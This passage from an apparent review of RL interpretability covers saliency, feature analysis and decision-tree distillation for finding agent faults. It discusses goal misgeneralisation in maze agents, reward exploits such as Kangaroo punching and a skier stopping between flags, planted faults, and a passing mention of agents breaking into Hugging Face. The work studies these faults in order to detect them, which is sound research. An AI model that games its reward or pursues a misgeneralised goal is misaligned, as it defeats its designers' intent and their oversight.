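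The edits tested whether the network could detect hazards, not which goal it pursued. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level, and the researchers point out that a network could split the credit between them in many ways and get much the same result. It could raise its estimate by 1 percentage point for each, or raise it by 3 for the coin and lower it by 1 for the wall. A feature that detects coins therefore does not show that the agent would follow a coin elsewhere. A critic's estimate also does not have to match the policy's goal, as Langosco and colleagues found when their agent ran through the wall that its critic assigned value to.

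The method also worked better on networks trained on many levels than on those trained on few. The researchers trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of them rated what percentage of each network's features made sense. Their ratings ranged from 70 to 96 per cent for networks trained on 100,000 levels, which completed 99 per cent of new levels, and from 4 to 53 per cent for those trained on 100 levels, which completed less than two thirds of new levels. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. If the pattern holds, features are hardest to interpret in the networks that most need checking, although finding mostly meaningless features in a network would itself be a warning sign.

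### A network with a known wrong goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the networks from Langosco and colleagues' cheese mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

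In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the two, always guessing "cheese" predicted its choice correctly 71.4 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point of choice, was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The network therefore seemed to pursue different goals in different circumstances, and was more likely to go for the cheese when it was nearby.

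The researchers looked at 128 channels halfway through the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. They identified 11 that were active where the cheese was. To check this, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. This changed the most probable action at the point of choice in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had cheese in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

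Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

The channels that Mini and colleagues found corresponded to the goal the designers wanted, not to the corner. Someone who found them without watching the mouse in other mazes could easily have concluded that it had learned the right goal.

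### Tests on agents with planted faults

Researchers can judge an inspection method more fairly if they know the right answer in advance. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested one on an agent that had to sort shapes into buckets by working out a rule that only the researchers knew. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the agent's internal activity with a few active features at a time. Some features matched particular actions under particular rules. But the agent had no known fault, so the study does not show that the method would find one.

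Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan a direct comparison. They will break agents on purpose, for example by making a temperature sensor read 5°C too high or by training an agent with a reward that it can exploit. An AI coding agent will then try to repair each one with the help of a single method, such as saliency maps or an extracted decision tree. The score is

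(performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance without the fault − performance when broken)

If an agent scores 20 with the fault, 100 without it and 60 after repair, the repair would get 0.5 because it recovers half of the lost score. If the coding agent could reach 0.4 without an explanation, the explanation method would get credit for only the remaining 0.1. The 0.4 is subtracted because the coding agent can read the source code and run experiments, so it may not need an explanation to find the fault.

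As of August 2026, Rachum and colleagues had published the design but no results. They predict that for some fault, at least one method will do worse than no explanation because it will draw attention to a real symptom rather than the cause.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that when researchers test a method on behaviours planted in language models, the results can depend heavily on how they trained the behaviour into the model, and that it is unclear whether a method that helps with planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones. The same doubt applies to the planted hint pixels, which were far more conspicuous than a shortcut such as following the opponent's paddle.

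## Extracting a readable surrogate and measuring its fidelity

Saliency maps and feature analysis leave people to work out what a network's internal activity means, whereas a surrogate gives them an explicit rule to read. The extraction method determines the states in which that rule is likely to match the network.

### DAgger

The simplest way to distil a network is to run it, record its action in each state, and train a decision tree to predict those actions. This works poorly if a small mistake leads to states missing from the recorded data. In the cart-pole task, for example, one push the wrong way may make the pole lean further than it ever did under the network's control. The tree has no training examples from such states, so it is likely to make another mistake.

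*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case. If an episode has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the surrogate differs from the teacher with probability ε in the states the teacher visits, the surrogate's total loss can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. With 200 steps and one mistake in a thousand, that is 40. If each mistake affected only the loss at the step where it occurred, the excess would be at most 0.2.

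Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), also trains the surrogate on states that the surrogate itself reaches:

1. Run the teacher and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Train a surrogate to predict the actions.
3. Run the surrogate, record the states it visits, and look up what the teacher would have done in each.
4. Add these examples to the earlier ones and train a new surrogate on all of them.
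5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times, then keep the surrogate that performs best in a separate check.

The extra cost is now at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states that the successive surrogates visit, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. u is small if the teacher can recover within a few steps, but if one wrong push makes the pole fall, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

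DAgger does better than plain imitation in practice. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* compared the two on classic control tasks and simulated robots, and DAgger's surrogates earned higher returns on both. Even so, the surrogates for the robots fell well short of their teachers on average.

As Dispoto and colleagues point out, DAgger needs a teacher that researchers can consult throughout the process, so a fixed set of recorded episodes isn't enough. DAgger also doesn't solve the coin-in-the-corridor problem. If the coin is always in cell 10, a tree with the single leaf "step right" visits the same states as its teacher, so further rounds add no new states.

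### VIPER

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues developed VIPER to make the surrogate concentrate on states where a wrong action is costly. It uses two quantities that many training algorithms already estimate. Q(s,a) is the return the teacher would get by taking action a in state s and then following its own policy, and V(s) is the return if it follows its policy from the start. VIPER gives each state the weight

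w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s,a)

Suppose a state has two actions, with values of 10 and 9.9. The teacher takes the better one, so the state's weight is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. In a second state, the values are 10 and 0, so the weight is 10. After each round of DAgger, VIPER draws a new training set from the collected examples in proportion to their weights. If each state appears once in the collection, VIPER is 100 times as likely to draw the second as the first. A standard tree-learning algorithm then fits a tree to the new set. A tree with few leaves will tend to use them for states where a wrong action loses the most value.

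The weight reflects the worst available action, even when the tree is unlikely to choose it. If a state's three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, its weight is 10 even if the tree only ever confuses the first two. The values are also the teacher's own estimates. If the teacher wrongly rates every action in a state as safe, VIPER gives that state little weight, even though someone looking for faults would want an accurate copy there. For teachers without action values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives each action, which measures how strongly the teacher prefers an action, not necessarily how much reward a mistake would lose.

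In Bastani and colleagues' experiments, VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger. In Pong, for example, a tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger. But in Kohler and colleagues' Pong experiments, trees of the same size did about equally well with either method. They suggest the results may differ because their teacher's action values were inaccurate or because they built their trees differently. Marton and colleagues found that VIPER did about as well as a simpler form of distillation when the trees had to be small.

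### A bound on return, not on behaviour

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for Q-DAgger, the general method on which VIPER is based. With enough rounds, and with high probability, at least one surrogate's return falls short of the teacher's by at most T times the average weighted training error, plus a small term. The proof assumes a kind of smooth optimisation that is impossible with decision trees, so the bound motivates VIPER but is not proven for it.

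Even where the bound applies, it covers only return. An example from Bastani and colleagues shows that policies can earn similar returns while behaving very differently. The agent starts in the middle of a row of 19 rooms. A door in the second room from the left leads to a prize of 30, and the room at the far right holds a prize of 29.5. The teacher walks left and takes the door.

A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the teacher in nine of the ten rooms it passes through, but it walks past the door and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right agrees with the teacher in only one of its ten rooms, yet earns 29.5. VIPER's weighting favours the second, which is the better choice if the designers plan to deploy the surrogate. If they plan to deploy the teacher and use the surrogate to understand it, they will wrongly conclude that the teacher goes right.

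Dispoto and colleagues try to preserve both the original policy's return and its behaviour. Their bound has one term for the return the surrogate loses and another for the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and their algorithm reduces both at once. The guarantee is weak in practice because the bound multiplies the squared difference by γ/(2(1 − γ)³), which is 495,000 for a discount factor of 0.99, while returns cannot exceed 100 if rewards are at most 1. The bound is therefore informative only if the policies are nearly identical in every state. As a training objective, it still penalises a surrogate that reaches the same return by choosing different actions.

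### INTERPRETER

Ordinary decision trees compare one feature at a time with a fixed number, which works badly for some policies. In Pong, the natural rule is to move up if the ball is higher than the paddle. If the ball and paddle can each be at eight heights, a tree that tests only single features needs at least 15 leaves to express this rule exactly, because it has to follow a diagonal boundary in horizontal and vertical steps. A tree that can test the difference between the two heights needs two leaves.

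Kohler and colleagues built a distillation method, INTERPRETER, around this idea. It gives the tree-learning algorithm the difference between every pair of features as well as the features themselves. Their version of Seaquest, a submarine game, has 172 features, which would give 14,706 pairs, so the method first removes features that never change. This leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs. The method then collects 10,000 steps in each of ten rounds of DAgger or Q-DAgger, keeps the best tree and translates it into a short Python program that people can read and edit.

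Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two, averaged over several runs. But they failed to control two simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper, and in a separate comparison they could not match the teacher at Tennis. Without the difference tests, no tree came near the teachers' scores on the Atari games.

Differences between features are easy to understand when both are positions on a screen, but the algorithm will subtract any two numbers. Kohler and colleagues also distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies fixed amounts on days 39, 45 and 80 after planting. Their program chose the same action as the expert's rule every time. Its first test subtracts days since planting from the amount of nitrogen, and another subtracts the plants' biomass from the nitrogen. An agronomist confirmed that the features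 it used made sense, but nobody could read the three-date schedule directly from those tests. A surrogate can therefore reproduce every action it was tested on while using different rules to select them.

### SYMPOL

SYMPOL, a method by Marton and colleagues, trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning instead of by imitation. Training algorithms for neural networks make many small adjustments, which are hard to apply to a tree because each node sends a state either left or right. SYMPOL keeps these hard splits when choosing actions, but calculates adjustments as if the splits were gradual. This allows a standard algorithm, PPO, to learn the feature and threshold each node tests and the action at each leaf. A neural network estimates future reward during training, but the trained tree chooses actions without it.

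To show what distillation loses, the researchers compared the reward of each trained policy with that of the tree people would read. They expressed the difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. A value above 0.8 usually counts as large.

The value of d was 3.449 for distilled trees of depth five, 2.527 for distilled trees of depth eight, and −0.019 for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's figure is close to zero by design, because the trained tree and the tree people read are the same. An ordinary network compared with itself in the same way had a d of 0.306, so some of the variation comes from measuring at different times.

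These effect sizes do not show how often a distilled tree chooses a different action, because they concern only reward. They also depend on how variable the rewards are. If a teacher always scores close to 500, a tree that scores 476 can have a large d despite keeping 95 per cent of the return. The returns themselves are more informative:

| Task | Network | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Directly trained |
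|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
| LavaGap | 0.760 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.953 |
| DistShift | 0.951 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.939 |

Distillation greatly reduced performance on the two control tasks but did not reduce it on DistShift. Marton and colleagues suggest that the simpler grid worlds are easier to distil because they involve no randomness and less complicated movement. Training a tree directly worked better than distillation on the first three tasks. But if designers deploy the network because it earns a higher return, they can learn little about it from the directly trained tree, which was not trained to imitate it.

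### Measuring fidelity

Most studies report fidelity as a comparison of returns. In the pruning study by Ringer and Tokic, the distilled tree for HalfCheetah kept 56 per cent of its teacher's return, and the one for Walker2d kept 46 per cent. An earlier tree by Bastani and colleagues kept 96 per cent on half-cheetah, but it had 9,757 nodes, and its teacher scored less than half as much as Ringer and Tokic's. The two half-cheetah trees had more similar returns than their teachers did, so much of the gap in fidelity comes from the difference between the teachers.

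A surrogate can also outperform its teacher. Ringer and Tokic's lunar lander tree scored 84 points higher than its teacher, possibly because the teacher had overfitted to its training episodes and the simpler tree had not. This is an advantage if the tree will be deployed, but it makes the tree less useful for finding the teacher's faults, because the tree lacks whatever lowered the teacher's score.

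Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, measured both return and agreement on actions. They trained a network to relieve overloaded lines in a small simulated power grid by changing how the grid's parts are connected, then distilled it into a decision tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of test states, and one of its top three in 99.9 per cent. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, against 37 for the network. One likely reason is that the network chose actions partly at random, while the tree always made the same choice in the same state.

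The two policies also relied most on different inputs. When the researchers scrambled one input at a time, the network's choices depended most on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree's depended most on which parts of the grid were connected. Such tests can mislead when inputs are correlated, as these probably are. Still, an engineer who read the tree to find out which inputs matter most to the network would probably get the wrong answer, even though the two policies usually choose the same action.

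Agreement also has weaknesses as a measure. If a teacher does nothing in 95 per cent of states, a tree that always does nothing agrees with it 95 per cent of the time. When actions are continuous quantities, some difference may be unavoidable. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) distilled a controller with continuous torques into a tree that can only choose from a fixed set. It monitored how close the tree's torques were to the controller's, but judged the tree mainly by whether it could maintain balance for 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes.

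Measured fidelity also depends on where the test states come from. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) tested a surrogate for the network controlling a simulated grazing animal on 512 random inputs, and the two differed on only three. Random inputs can reveal differences in situations that the animal seldom meets, but many of those inputs may never occur. States from ordinary episodes are realistic but leave out the unusual situations that would reveal a shortcut.

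A more useful test for finding faults would compare teacher and surrogate in scenes that designers have altered, for example by moving the coin. If both ignore the coin, the surrogate has reproduced the fault. Neither high agreement in the original scenes nor equal returns can show this. Bastani and colleagues found a starting position from which their tree could lose the simplified version of Pong. The network did not lose from there, although both policies had perfect scores.

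### Size and readability

Larger trees can copy a network more closely but take longer to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with about 1,800 tests per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. At ten seconds a test, reading the larger tree once would take nearly 12 hours. Marton and colleagues' distilled trees of depth eight averaged 291.6 nodes, nearly six times as many as the trees they trained directly.

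Ringer and Tokic tried to shrink trees after distillation. Their main method removes the branches that the policy uses least, runs the smaller tree, and restores a branch if the return has dropped too far. On a version of lunar lander with continuous actions, the original tree had 1,024 leaves and achieved 90 per cent of the teacher's return. This fell to 59 per cent with 120 leaves but rose to 78 per cent with 32. The results varied so much between episodes that the apparent recovery may be partly chance, but most of the original leaves evidently contributed little to the return.

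Other surrogates use linear rules in place of many yes-or-no tests. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) divide the states into regions and give each region its own rule. They object that most distillation only matches actions, and they use the teacher's value estimates to decide where to add regions. Three rules were enough to drive a car up a hill, and the researchers could explain each one. A simulated walking robot needed about 117 rules and still scored only 226, compared with the teacher's 313. With 24 inputs and four outputs per rule, that surrogate contains about 11,700 numbers, so it is hardly easier to read than a small network.

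The surrogate for the grazing animal is a single formula. The animal moves left, up or right, toward the most grass, until its age exceeds all three amounts of grass, and then moves down. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* argues that even a tree with five tests is harder to understand, because a reader has to trace each path separately. That is plausible for this policy, but few policies are likely to be simple enough to write as one short formula.

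### Rare states

A surrogate can only copy what its teacher does in states that somebody has collected. Kohler and colleagues collect 100,000 steps per run, and *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* uses the same number of training examples. Suppose a hazard comes up once in a million steps and the samples are independent. The chance that at least one of 100,000 samples contains it is

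1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 per cent. In the other 90.5 per cent of cases, the tree's action in the hazard depends entirely on which leaf the state happens to fall into. It would take about 3 million samples to have a 95 per cent chance of including the hazard even once.

Real samples are even less likely to include the hazard, because consecutive steps resemble one another. If each encounter with the hazard lasts ten steps, encounters begin only once in ten million steps, and 100,000 consecutive steps have about a 1 per cent chance of including one. VIPER's weighting doesn't help, since it applies only to states already collected. A fidelity test would probably miss the gap too. A test set of 20,000 independent states, the size used in the multi-agent study, has a 2 per cent chance of containing the hazard, and a surrogate that always got the hazard wrong would lose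 only one millionth of its agreement.

Pruning can make the problem worse. A branch that handles a rare hazard is among the least used, and if the hazard doesn't occur while researchers are measuring the return, removing the branch appears harmless.

Designers can collect more of the states they consider dangerous. Dmitruka and Freivalds kept only states in which at least one power line was carrying more than 85 per cent of its limit, so that calm periods did not dominate the training set. This required them to know in advance what a dangerous state looks like. Their surrogate tree still briefly pushed one line above 120 per cent of its limit in an episode that it otherwise completed successfully. They warn that a surrogate may agree with its teacher overall yet fail in rare cases that matter for safety.

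### Missing features

More samples cannot make up for information missing from the surrogate's input. Kohler and colleagues note that systems that list the objects in a scene may treat the walls in Ms. Pac-Man as background, although a player needs them to find a way through the maze. Suppose two scenes have the same characters in the same places but different walls, and a teacher that takes the screen as input goes left in the first and up in the second. A tree that receives only the characters' positions has to choose the same action in both. If the first scene makes up 60 per cent of such cases, the tree can agree with its teacher in at most 60 per cent of them, whatever its size.

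Kohler and colleagues give another example from Seaquest, where the submarine must surface before it runs out of oxygen. If the feature list leaves out the oxygen gauge, the tree cannot base a decision on it. Low agreement might alert researchers to such an omission. An omitted feature is harder to notice if another feature can stand in for it, because the tree will use that one instead and may still score well.

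The designer's choice of input features limits which shortcuts a reader can find in a surrogate. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree received only the movements of the ball and the player's own paddle, while its teacher saw the whole screen. The tree earned a perfect score, but it could not have revealed whether its teacher was following the opponent's paddle, as Delfosse and colleagues' agent did, because the opponent was not among the tree's inputs. Designers are most likely to leave out features that seem irrelevant, such as the score display that affected the agents in Amidar.

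### Surrogates for language-model agents

Researchers have extracted readable policies from language models that make a narrow kind of decision. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) uses the language model GPT-6 Luna to supervise a simulated warehouse robot. An ordinary controller steers the robot, which can get stuck behind obstacles missing from the controller's map. Every two seconds, the language model receives a report with about forty named fields and chooses one of six responses, such as waiting, planning a new route or calling a person.

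The model's answers become rules in a decision tree. Once the model has given the same answer in more than one episode, the tree handles similar reports, and the system queries the model only about unfamiliar ones. After each training episode, the researchers replay it in the simulator without each intervention to check whether that intervention was needed. They drop a rule once ten of its interventions have been unnecessary or harmful and no more than one has been needed.

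On 20 new layouts where the controller always failed on its own, the finished trees made the right decisions in an average of 18.3, compared with 16.3 for the language model and 18 for handwritten rules. The trees did not consult the language model.

The trees did well partly because they were not faithful copies of the model. The model tended to make the robot wait whenever a pedestrian was ahead, and the replays led to the removal of that rule. A tree that only copied the model's answers kept the rule and succeeded in 192 of the 200 training layouts, compared with 198 for the tree without it. Someone who read the better tree would not learn that the model tended to make the robot wait.

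Ceder and colleagues list several similar systems, including one that turns a language model's reasoning into a policy tree. A harder test of extraction would use a model whose true rule is known. *Pando* (2026) provides such models by training them to make yes-or-no decisions according to randomly generated trees over ten named fields. It does not claim that the models represent the rules internally as trees.

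All of these decisions have named inputs or a short list of possible answers. An agent that writes code and runs commands, like those that broke into Hugging Face, instead reads long, varied text, and its next action can be almost any string of characters. Nobody appears to have extracted a readable surrogate for the whole policy of such an agent.

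## Faults found by reading a decision-tree policy

Most published cases where people found or confirmed a fault by reading a tree policy come from three Atari games (Pong, Kangaroo and Seaquest) and the grid world DistShift. Pong is the most informative because it is the only one of the four where the researchers say nobody had known about the fault. In the other three, they had good reason to expect the fault before they looked at the tree.

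### The shortcut in Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the other misses. The agent controls the right paddle and the game controls the left. The first to 21 points wins, so the final score, the agent's points minus the opponent's, lies between −21 and 21.

Delfosse and colleagues developed SCoBots, agents that choose an action in three steps. A program first lists the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties. Fixed formulas turn this list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A decision tree then picks the action. The researchers trained a small neural network on the relations and used VIPER to distill it into the tree. The tree averaged 17.2 in Pong, about the same as a network that learned from pixels (16.4) and a little better than the human reference score (14.6).

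The researchers followed the tree's path for one moment of play and found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, while the ball seemed to matter very little. This was odd, since the obvious rule is to compare one's own paddle with the ball. They then examined the opponent and found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay.

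To measure how well the two heights agree, they let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996, where 1 would mean that either height could be calculated exactly from the other by a linear formula. A rough calculation shows why this is good enough to play by. The agent's paddle can move over a range of 156 pixels. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the same range, its standard deviation is 156/√12, or about 45 pixels, and the typical error in estimating it from the opponent's paddle is

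√(1 − 0.996²) × 45 ≈ 4 pixels

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so if its centre is 4 pixels off, it still hits the ball.

An agent that follows the opponent therefore earns nearly the same return in training as one that follows the ball, as with the two policies in the corridor. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to follow the opponent because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal. That could be true of networks that learn from pixels, but it is less convincing for SCoBots, which got the objects' positions from the game's memory.

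One path through a tree covers one kind of situation, and other paths might have used the ball more. Reading that path gave good reason to suspect a shortcut, but it took an experiment to show how much the agent depended on it.

### Changing the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues first made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, so an agent that followed the ball should have coped. Instead, the tree and the pixel-based networks both fell to about the level of random play (−20.7). Saliency maps had not revealed this problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

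This test is somewhat imprecise for a pixel-based network. A screen with only one paddle never occurred in training, so the network might play badly on it even if it had not used the opponent to locate the ball. A second variation, Lazy Enemy, avoids this problem by changing how the opponent moves without changing how anything on the screen looks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes the opponent as staying still while the ball flies away from it and moving again after the agent hits the ball.

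Blüml and colleagues produce this variation in three steps:

1. Find the cell in the console's memory that holds the ball's horizontal speed.
2. While the game runs, check whether that number is positive, which means that the ball is moving towards the agent.
3. If it is, overwrite the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

The opponent therefore stops revealing the ball's height just when the agent needs it. The game should get easier for a player who watches the ball, since the opponent may be in the wrong place when the ball comes back. People did perform better in this version.

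Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of pixel-based agent on it. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are later relatives of DQN.

| Agent | Original Pong | Lazy Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

A score of 19 means winning by 21 points to 2, and −15 means losing by 6 to 21. Five of the agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's score dropped by only 3 points, and the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap, so it may not have got worse. Agents trained on Pong evidently learn the shortcut often, but not always. Blüml and colleagues suspect that IMPALA's training method made it more robust in general, but they did not test this.

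Even Lazy Enemy does not show exactly what the networks do with the opponent's paddle. Freezing the opponent often puts the ball and that paddle at heights that hardly ever occurred together in training, which might confuse a network in some other way. A more direct experiment would put the ball and the opponent's paddle at different heights and record which the agent moves towards. Langosco and colleagues did something similar when they made their maze agent choose between the right colour and the right shape.

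The decision tree showed that one object-centric agent compared the two paddles. Because the tree was distilled from that agent's own small network, it provided no evidence about networks that learn from pixels. Only the altered games showed that those networks fail too.

Reading the tree gave the researchers the idea of changing the opponent. The idea was valuable because others had missed it, although Pong had been a standard test for about ten years. Greydanus and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that their Pong agent was exploiting a predictable opponent, but they did not change the opponent to check.

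### Two repairs

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the fault by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent. The new tree averaged 17.5 in the ordinary game, no worse than before, and could also play against the hidden opponent. According to the researchers, it won by returning steep shots that the opponent had trouble catching, which does not require knowing where the opponent is.

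An agent that plays at random scores a point only about once in 2,230 steps, so learning starts slowly. To speed it up, the researchers added a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height, and winning shots then came about once in 820 steps. The added reward also seems to have prevented the shortcut, since the researchers observed that agents trained with it did not rely on the opponent.

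Kohler and colleagues repaired a Pong policy without any retraining. Their method, INTERPRETER, had produced a short program with six conditions, one of which used the opponent's height. In plain words, that part of the program was:

```
if the ball is towards the opponent's side:
    if the opponent's paddle is above a set height:  move down
    otherwise:                                       move up
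```

An earlier condition already handles cases where the agent's paddle is far above the ball. The researchers replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height in that one test. The edited program did as well as before in ordinary Pong, where the two heights are almost always the same, and its score no longer dropped in Lazy Enemy.

The rule is strange because, if heights count from the top of the screen, as they usually do in Atari games and as the program's other rules suggest, it moves the agent's paddle down when the opponent is high and up when the opponent is low, instead of simply following the opponent. Kohler and colleagues did not need to understand the rule to repair it, because they knew from earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues that it should not use the opponent's height. Someone who had never heard of the shortcut might have read the same six conditions and seen nothing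 wrong, since a Pong player can reasonably pay attention to the opponent.

A summary of the program would have helped even less. Kohler and colleagues also ranked the inputs of small INTERPRETER programs by importance, and they report that the Pong program bases its decisions on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball. Three of the six conditions in the program they printed do use this distance. But the one condition on the opponent's height was enough to cause a drop in performance on Lazy Enemy, and a reader who saw only the most important input would have missed that condition.

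### Why an earlier Pong tree could not show the shortcut

Bastani and colleagues extracted a 769-node decision tree for Atari Pong in 2018, six years before anyone reported the shortcut. The tree had no inputs describing the opponent, so it seems it could not have revealed the shortcut, though there are two complications.

First, the shortcut might have left an indirect trace. The opponent's paddle lags slightly behind the ball, so a network that follows the paddle would react to where the ball was a moment earlier. The tree's inputs included the ball's speed, which can be used to work out that earlier position. A tree that copied such a network very accurately would therefore also react slightly late. But nobody is likely to notice a slight delay spread over hundreds of nodes, or to guess its cause if they did.

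Second, there may have been no shortcut to reveal. Bastani and colleagues' teacher was a DQN that saw the whole screen. When other researchers later changed the opponent, the DQN agents they tested failed. This one probably would have too, but the 2018 paper reports no such test.

The opponent was not among the tree's inputs, so the tree could not have depended on seeing it, whatever the teacher did. Delfosse and colleagues later made effectively the same repair, and their retrained agent shows that a policy can play well without seeing the opponent. If the teacher did use the shortcut, the tree would have been the safer policy to deploy but a misleading description of the network, because an engineer who read it would have concluded that the network followed the ball.

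Bastani and colleagues extracted the tree to prove things about it, not to explain the network, so they can't be blamed for this. By contrast, the fault could be seen in the SCoBots tree because its designers had initially included an object that a good player does not need.

### Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo on the bottom floor has to climb to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey. The game gives points for reaching the joey but also for punching monkeys. According to Delfosse and colleagues, an agent can score more by staying on the bottom floor and punching than by climbing, and agents tend to learn this. If the agent is meant to play as the manual describes, the reward is misspecified.

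The paper prints the path through the tree for one moment of the game, but it explains the fault using the manual and the points system. It doesn't present the fault as a discovery, and anyone who watched the agent briefly could see that it was not climbing, so the tree added little here.

The scores support their account of the reward only after long training. The original tree averaged 2,777 points, while a repaired one that completed the level every time averaged 4,050, so the intended behaviour scored higher than what the first tree had learned. But the PPO agent that Blüml and colleagues trained for ten times as many frames averaged 13,525, and it lost all of those points when they removed the monkeys and coconuts.

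Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward for progress towards the joey. The agent receives it for moving towards the next way up, which is left on some floors and right on the others, and receives a smaller amount for moving upwards. This worked, but only because they knew the route and wrote it into the reward. An agent trained this way may have learned the route without learning to look for the joey.

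Adding rewards can also create new faults. In the game Skiing, where the player must pass between pairs of flags, the researchers added a reward that depended on the skier's distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, and the researchers had to add another reward, for speed, before it would ski down the slope. The final agent averaged −6,530, compared with −17,098 for random play and −4,336 for people. The researchers show the stopped skier in a picture from the game, where the fault is visible without the decision tree.

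### Seaquest

The manual for Seaquest, the submarine game, tells players to rescue as many divers as they can. Kohler and colleagues say that the game gives points for killing enemies but none for each diver saved, and that both their network and the program they extracted from it failed to bring divers to the surface. (The game must give points for something besides killing enemies, because people in Blüml and colleagues' study did better in a version without any.)

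Kohler and colleagues added one line at the start of the program that makes the submarine go up whenever the horizontal position of a certain diver is greater than zero. They don't explain this test, but presumably the position is zero when there is no such diver, so the line means "if there is a diver to save, go up". The share of episodes in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.

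This is a large improvement for one line of code, and it would be hard to make such a specific change to a neural network. However, an episode counts as a success if the program saves even one diver, so the result does not show that the edited program saves as many as possible.

Reading the program would probably not have revealed the fault. In the corridor example, the fault was noticeable because the coin was missing from the tree. But two conditions in the Seaquest program compare a diver's height with a shark's, so a reader checking for divers would have found them. Other conditions are hard to make sense of, including three that subtract a horizontal position from a vertical one or the reverse. For example, one subtracts a submarine's distance across the screen from a shark's height.

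The researchers cite Delfosse and colleagues for the fault in the reward, so they knew what to look for. They noted that the most important inputs did not reflect the game's goal, then watched the agent play and saw it fighting sharks. The readable program helped them repair the fault, but they did not need it to find the fault.

### DistShift

Marton and colleagues trained their DistShift tree directly with reinforcement learning, so its fault cannot come from distillation. The agent sees a three-by-three block of squares, and each node of the tree tests whether a particular object, such as lava or a wall, is on a particular square. The agent follows the wall by keeping an empty square on its left. It had learned not to step into lava, but not how to get around it. This was enough in the training layout because the wall led to the goal.

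Following a wall is a reasonable strategy for this agent, because it sees only nearby squares and its tree has no memory, so it cannot head for a goal on the other side of the room. But it should walk into the goal when the goal comes into view. Retraining with random positions for the goal and the lava produced a tree that did this and also avoided walls and lava. Comparing the two trees makes the fault in the first much clearer than reading the first one alone does.

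DistShift is designed to test for misgeneralisation, so Marton and colleagues had good reason to expect that an agent would fail if they moved the goal. By reading the tree, they found out which wrong rule the agent had learned, which they could not have known from the design of the task. They could predict from that rule that the agent would get stuck in other layouts, and it did.

### Later work and possible misses

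*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), which Delfosse co-wrote, returns to the Pong example and points out that describing a scene as objects does not remove the correlation between the ball and the opponent's paddle. It proposes extracting a causal model of the game, so that the agent would keep returning the ball even if the opponent stopped moving. Marton's *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reuses DistShift as a case study and adds two more examples of randomised layouts. The wind farm rule that Bruninx and colleagues found in 2026 is newer and matters more in practice than these examples, but their surrogate was not a tree.

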